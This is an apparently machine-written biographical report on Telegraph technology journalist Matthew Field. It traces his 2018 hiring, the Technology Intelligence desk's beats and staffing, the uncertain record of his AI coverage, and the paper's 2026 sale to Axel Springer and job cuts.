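# Matthew Field: career of a Telegraph technology journalist and his coverage of artificial intelligence

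## Freelance work and the move to The Telegraph in 2018

Matthew Field is a British journalist who has written about technology for The Telegraph, a London daily newspaper, since 2018. He came to the paper as a freelancer and joined its technology desk, which was expanding at the time. His first known subject was consumer technology, and he began covering artificial intelligence later. He is not Matt Field of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who also writes about technology, or the British diplomat Matt Field, who became ambassador to Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2018 and to the Czech Republic in 2023.

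### Before The Telegraph

The only fact on record about Field's working life before 2018 comes from his new employer, The Telegraph, which described him as "previously a freelance technology journalist" when it named its technology team. Charlotte Tobitt reported this in *Telegraph announces six new hires for technology team* for the trade publication Press Gazette. Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, ran a fuller version of the announcement with almost the same wording. Both reports rest on the newspaper's statement, so they don't corroborate each other.

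The Telegraph did not name any outlet that had published Field's work. It named the employers that the other outside hires were leaving (The Lawyer for Natasha Bernal, The Sun for Joseph Archer and Business Insider UK for James Cook), but Field, as a freelance, had no employer to name. The paper's description of him as a freelance covers only what he was doing when it hired him. It does not establish how long he had freelanced or whether he had held a staff job before that.

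It is not known which publications bought Field's work, whether he held an earlier staff post, or whether he trained in journalism. Notices of later promotions give these details for some of his colleagues. When James Titcomb came home from running the paper's Silicon Valley bureau to take a new job, *Titcomb, Silicon Valley bureau chief for Telegram, becoming tech editor* (Roush, 2021) listed his reporting job at the London business paper City A.M. and his master's degree from City University London. No comparable notice for Field has come to light.

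Old bylines are an unreliable guide to Field's freelance work because his namesake at the *Bulletin* writes about subjects, including disruptive technologies and cyber security, that a freelance technology journalist in Britain might also have covered. The name and subject alone would not be enough to attribute an early article signed "Matt Field" to the Telegraph reporter.

### The desk he joined

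The Telegraph already had technology reporters and a technology editor when it launched a much larger operation in March 2018 under a new name, Technology Intelligence. The name covered both the desk and the section it produced. Nick Hugh, chief executive of Telegraph Media Group, presented it at Advertising Week Europe, an industry conference in London, on 19 March 2018, the date on BusinessCloud's *The Telegraph launches Technology Intelligence venture* (2018). Tobitt reported in *The Telegraph aims to become UK’s ‘leading publisher of technology journalism’* that the paper aimed to become "the leading UK publisher of technology journalism" and was creating 12 jobs to do so.

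The idea was Hugh's own, according to Ben Wright, the group's business editor, in Roxhill Media's *telegraph targets tech*. (Roxhill runs a database of journalists for public relations firms.) Hugh had worked at Yahoo and thought that Britain's mainstream press covered technology badly. Wright said the new team would report on the big technology companies, most of them American, and on the British technology scene; show how firms in other industries were coping with new technology; and follow the effects of automation, AI and large-scale data on society and the policies governments adopted in response.

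The Telegraph launched the technology section partly to persuade readers to register. It wanted 3 million registered users by the end of 2018 and 10 million in the long run, according to Digiday's *The Telegraph launches new tech section with 15 staffers*. Allister Heath, who led the project, told Digiday that the section would help to bring them in. Most of the coverage would sit behind the paper's metered "premium" paywall, which let in registered users and subscribers. Readers would get a daily technology page in the newspaper's business section, a new section on the website and app, a newsletter, and a short spoken bulletin for Amazon's Echo speakers.

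The paper was open about the desk's political purpose too. Heath, who edited The Sunday Telegraph and was the group's head of business, said the desk would press for policies to "unleash an entrepreneurial revolution". In its opening series, the special correspondent Harry de Quetteville looked at the race to build the first trillion-dollar company and argued that Britain might produce it. It is hard to say how far any of this shaped an individual reporter's work, though a campaign for start-ups bears more directly on someone covering British companies than on someone covering new phones.

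Heath led the whole project. The Telegraph hired Robin Pagnamenta, deputy business editor of The Times, as head of Technology Intelligence in London, responsible for all the technology journalism. Ellie Zolfagharifard joined from Mail Online as news editor, also in London. Titcomb, previously technology editor, took charge of a new San Francisco bureau, the largest the paper had ever opened abroad.

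Accounts of the desk's size differ. At the launch, the paper described a team of 14 journalists, nine in London and five in Silicon Valley, some of whom were already on staff. In an early staffing notice, Agility PR expected 12 journalists across the two countries. Wright put the full team at ten in London and six in San Francisco. Digiday reported that the paper was hiring 15 new people in cities including Brussels, Taipei, Tel Aviv and Washington, and Roush (2018) repeated part of that report in *The Telegraph launches tech section that includes U.S. reporters*.

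Digiday's version is the least consistent with what followed. Tobitt reported at the launch that recruitment was still going on, so it is very unlikely that 15 people were already in place. The Telegraph later named 12 people, six from outside and six from its own staff, and none was posted to Brussels, Taipei or Tel Aviv. Digiday's figure was probably a count of planned posts, some of them outside journalism, since it described the hires as "mostly in editorial".

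### The appointment

Field was one of the six outsiders, with Pagnamenta, Zolfagharifard, Cook, Bernal and Archer. He was one of four Technology Intelligence reporters, alongside Bernal, Archer and Hannah Boland, who moved from the paper's business night shift. The four ranked below a head of desk, a news editor and two special correspondents. Field's job was different from that of technology editor, which Titcomb was leaving.

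The exact date of the announcement is unknown; Talking Biz News reported only that the paper made it on a Thursday. Tobitt's report on the hires refers back to the launch "in March", which suggests that she was writing in April or later. The Telegraph had hoped at the launch to have its full team working within about a month, which also points to the spring. Titcomb was still in London as technology editor at the time of the announcement, and Roush dates Titcomb's time as Silicon Valley bureau chief from August 2018. A Thursday between April and August 2018 fits the evidence, more likely early in that period than late. Field's first day at work is also unknown.

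### How the desk divided its subjects

At the launch, The Telegraph had set out five themes for the section: companies, the political and social effects of technology, British start-ups, development, and devices. InPublishing's *The Telegraph announces Technology Intelligence* describes them most fully. Development included AI, virtual reality, cyber security, driverless cars and cryptocurrency, while devices covered news and reviews of consumer products.

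By the autumn the desk had turned these themes into beats for its reporters. Pagnamenta and de Quetteville spoke at an event for public relations people, and Roxhill Media published a list of the team afterwards. The list is undated, but one reporter on it was due to start "in November", and another, Hasan Chowdhury, is listed as a new appointment in an Agility PR notice that seems to date from about September 2018. The table combines Roxhill's list with the reporters' previous jobs, as given in The Telegraph's announcement.

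| Journalist | Previous job | Role or subject in autumn 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Pagnamenta | The Times | Head of Technology Intelligence |
| Ellie Zolfagharifard | Mail Online | News editor |
| Harry de Quetteville | Telegraph comment editor | Long articles, podcast series |
| James Cook | Business Insider UK | Cyber security, investigations |
| Hannah Boland | Telegraph business night reporter | Start-ups, British technology companies |
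| Natasha Bernal | The Lawyer | Legal affairs |
| Joseph Archer | The Sun | AI, robotics, technology in medicine |
| Tom Hoggins | Telegraph gaming correspondent | Video games, leisure technology |
| Hasan Chowdhury | Not in the announcement | Cryptocurrencies, batteries |
| Olivia Rudgard | Not in the announcement | Technology and society |
| James Titcomb | Telegraph technology editor | Silicon Valley bureau chief; Amazon |
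| Olivia Feld | Not in the announcement | Senior US reporter, due in November |
| Margi Murphy | Telegraph technology reporter | US reporter; Google |
| Matthew Field | Freelance | US reporter; consumer technology |
| Laurence Dodds | Telegraph assistant comment editor | US reporter; Netflix |

In 2018, Archer covered AI, along with robotics and medicine, while Field covered consumer technology. Heath had told the trade press that technology journalism "used to be about devices" and was now about everything. Of the beats on the list, Field's was the closest to that earlier focus on devices.

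The division can't have been strict, because the list assigns nobody to Apple, Facebook or Microsoft, and a national newspaper would not have ignored them. Apple would fit under consumer technology, though Roxhill did not list it there. Reporters can also write about a colleague's subject when news breaks. The list shows who would normally have been the first choice for an AI story in late 2018, but Field may still have written some.

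### London or the United States

Roxhill's list describes Field as "US Tech Intelligence Reporter", which raises the question of whether he worked in America. The Telegraph announced that Murphy and Dodds would move to San Francisco but gave no location for Field. This is only weak evidence that he was based elsewhere, because the announcement also gave no location for Bernal, Boland, Archer or Cook. Titcomb was to run a team of five in San Francisco, and the paper had named only two people to work under him there.

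The later list suggests that Field had an American posting. With him among the US staff, it has ten people in the London group and five in the American group. These totals match the number Wright had given for a full London team and the size of the Silicon Valley office that the paper had promised in March. If Field were counted in London, the totals would be 11 and four. His name also appears in the middle of the American group, between Murphy and Dodds, so whoever drew up the list thought of him as part of that group, and a stray "US" typed in front of a London reporter's title would not be enough to explain the entry.

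However, the list was carelessly compiled. It gives Bernal's name as "Bernard" and misspells the name of the desk. Field's title combines two others on the list, since Murphy and Dodds are each "US Tech Reporter" and Boland and Archer are each "Tech Intelligence Reporter". He may have transferred from London and kept his old title, or someone may have muddled two entries. His beat also differs from those of Titcomb, Murphy and Dodds, who each cover a single American company, while Field covers a category of products that a reporter could follow from either country.

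Even if the label "US reporter" is correct, it does not establish which city Field worked in, or even that he lived in the United States, because it could describe what he covered. Digiday's account of the launch had mentioned Washington as well as Silicon Valley. A run of articles with San Francisco datelines (the place names printed at the head of a report) or a profile by the newspaper would settle the matter, but neither has turned up. The staffing figures alone make an American posting in late 2018 somewhat more likely than not, but it remains unconfirmed.

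## From general technology reporting to artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

Field's career is much harder to follow after 2018. Roxhill Media's staff list from autumn 2018 gives his latest confirmed title, "US Tech Intelligence Reporter", with consumer technology as his beat. His author page on The Telegraph's website and his dated articles would be the best evidence for later years, but neither has been examined for this report. The gaps below therefore reflect missing research and don't suggest that he stayed in the same job or wrote nothing about AI.

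### Job titles after 2018

James Titcomb, rather than Field, became technology editor when the post changed hands in 2021. Titcomb had held the post before he left for San Francisco. Roush reported the appointment on 16 June 2021 and wrote that Titcomb had overseen five reporters as Silicon Valley bureau chief. Roush did not name the reporters, so it is unclear from his report whether Field had worked in the American team.

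It is not known whether Field was later promoted to a senior reporting job. No confirmed record lists him as an editor.

### Artificial intelligence in his reporting

The date of Field's first AI story is unknown. Joseph Archer covered AI in late 2018, and it is unclear when, or whether, Field formally took over any of that coverage. Field probably wrote about AI from 2023 at the latest, since ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, the British government held an international summit on AI safety a year later, and a technology reporter on a national newspaper would have found the subject hard to avoid. No dated article yet supports this guess. His beat in 2025 and 2026 is also unconfirmed, including how much it included AI labs, AI safety, government policy or British technology companies.

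A "Matt Field" byline is even less reliable for identifying the Telegraph journalist's articles on AI safety than for identifying his work from the freelance years. Another Matt Field works at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the dangers of new technology are a natural subject for that magazine.

No opinion about AI can safely be attributed to Field either, because no signed comment piece, interview or post by him on the subject has been confirmed. Two of his senior colleagues, Robin Pagnamenta and Harry de Quetteville, discussed AI in public as the panellists at the 2018 event for public relations people. Roxhill Media's summary of the main points includes a prediction that kinds of intelligence "far beyond that of the human mind" were about to appear, and adds optimistically that AI would let people "evolve in areas beyond human capacity". The summary does not attribute the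 prediction to either man by name. Field was not on the panel and may not share his colleagues' views.

### The change of owner and the 2026 job cuts

The Telegraph spent three years without a settled owner before the German publisher Axel Springer bought it in 2026. An earlier takeover by RedBird IMI, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment venture, had worried the previous British government because of Abu Dhabi's record of press censorship. That government triggered a quick resale and changed the law to bar foreign governments from controlling British newspapers, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. RedBird, the American partner in the venture, then tried to buy the paper under a different structure but dropped its bid in late 2025.

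That November, RedBird IMI agreed to sell The Telegraph to DMGT, which owns the Daily Mail, for £400m upfront and another £100m within two years. In February 2026 the government issued a public interest intervention notice over the deal. Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, then outbid DMGT with an offer of £575m in cash. Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer ousts DMGT with deal to buy Telegraph for £575m*, reported the agreement on 6 March, along with a promise of investment to make The Telegraph the leading centre-right publication in the world.

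The sale completed on 30 June, after regulators in the UK, Ireland and Austria had approved it. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Axel Springer promises ‘AI-powered transformation’ as it completes Telegraph deal* that Axel Springer announced the same day that Anna Jones was stepping down as chief executive of the Telegraph group. Carolin Hulshoff Pol, who had run Axel Springer's German title Welt, would replace her.

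The Telegraph group was under some financial strain when Axel Springer bought it. Its revenue fell by 2% to £273.2m in 2025, despite gains in digital subscriptions and advertising, and it made a pre-tax loss of £3.9m. Its cash flow had also turned negative, and Axel Springer lent it £7m months before agreeing to buy it, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Axel Springer gave Telegraph £7m loan months before takeover*.

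On Friday 23 October 2026 the company told staff by email that it would cut up to 100 jobs. Katz (2026), in *Axel Springer to Cut 100 Telegraph Jobs in AI Overhaul*, also put the number at roughly 100. Brooker (2026), in *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*, reported that the scale of the cuts shocked staff at first because Axel Springer had promised investment. Hulshoff Pol said in her memo that the long sale had limited the paper's ability to invest and adapt, and that she wanted to turn it into a "global, AI-powered premium media and intelligence business". The company planned to use AI and data to change what it offered readers, and to look for more readers abroad, particularly for its coverage of foreign affairs, defence and business.

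Staff whose jobs were at risk received a second email an hour and a half after the first, according to The New World's *Brexiteers are leaving the Telegraph* (2026), a gossip column in a magazine hostile to the paper's politics. The column reported that the comment team would merge with features and lifestyle, and that the culture, fashion and sport departments would lose staff. It also named several columnists and senior editors who were reportedly leaving.

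It is not known whether the cuts affected Field. The New World mentions neither him nor the technology desk, but this is only slight evidence that he kept his job, because it was passing on rumours about some of The Telegraph's best-known names and had little reason to list reporters. The plan to expand business coverage abroad might help technology reporters, since The Telegraph gave technology a daily page in its business section in 2018, but it might equally lead to a reorganisation of the desk.
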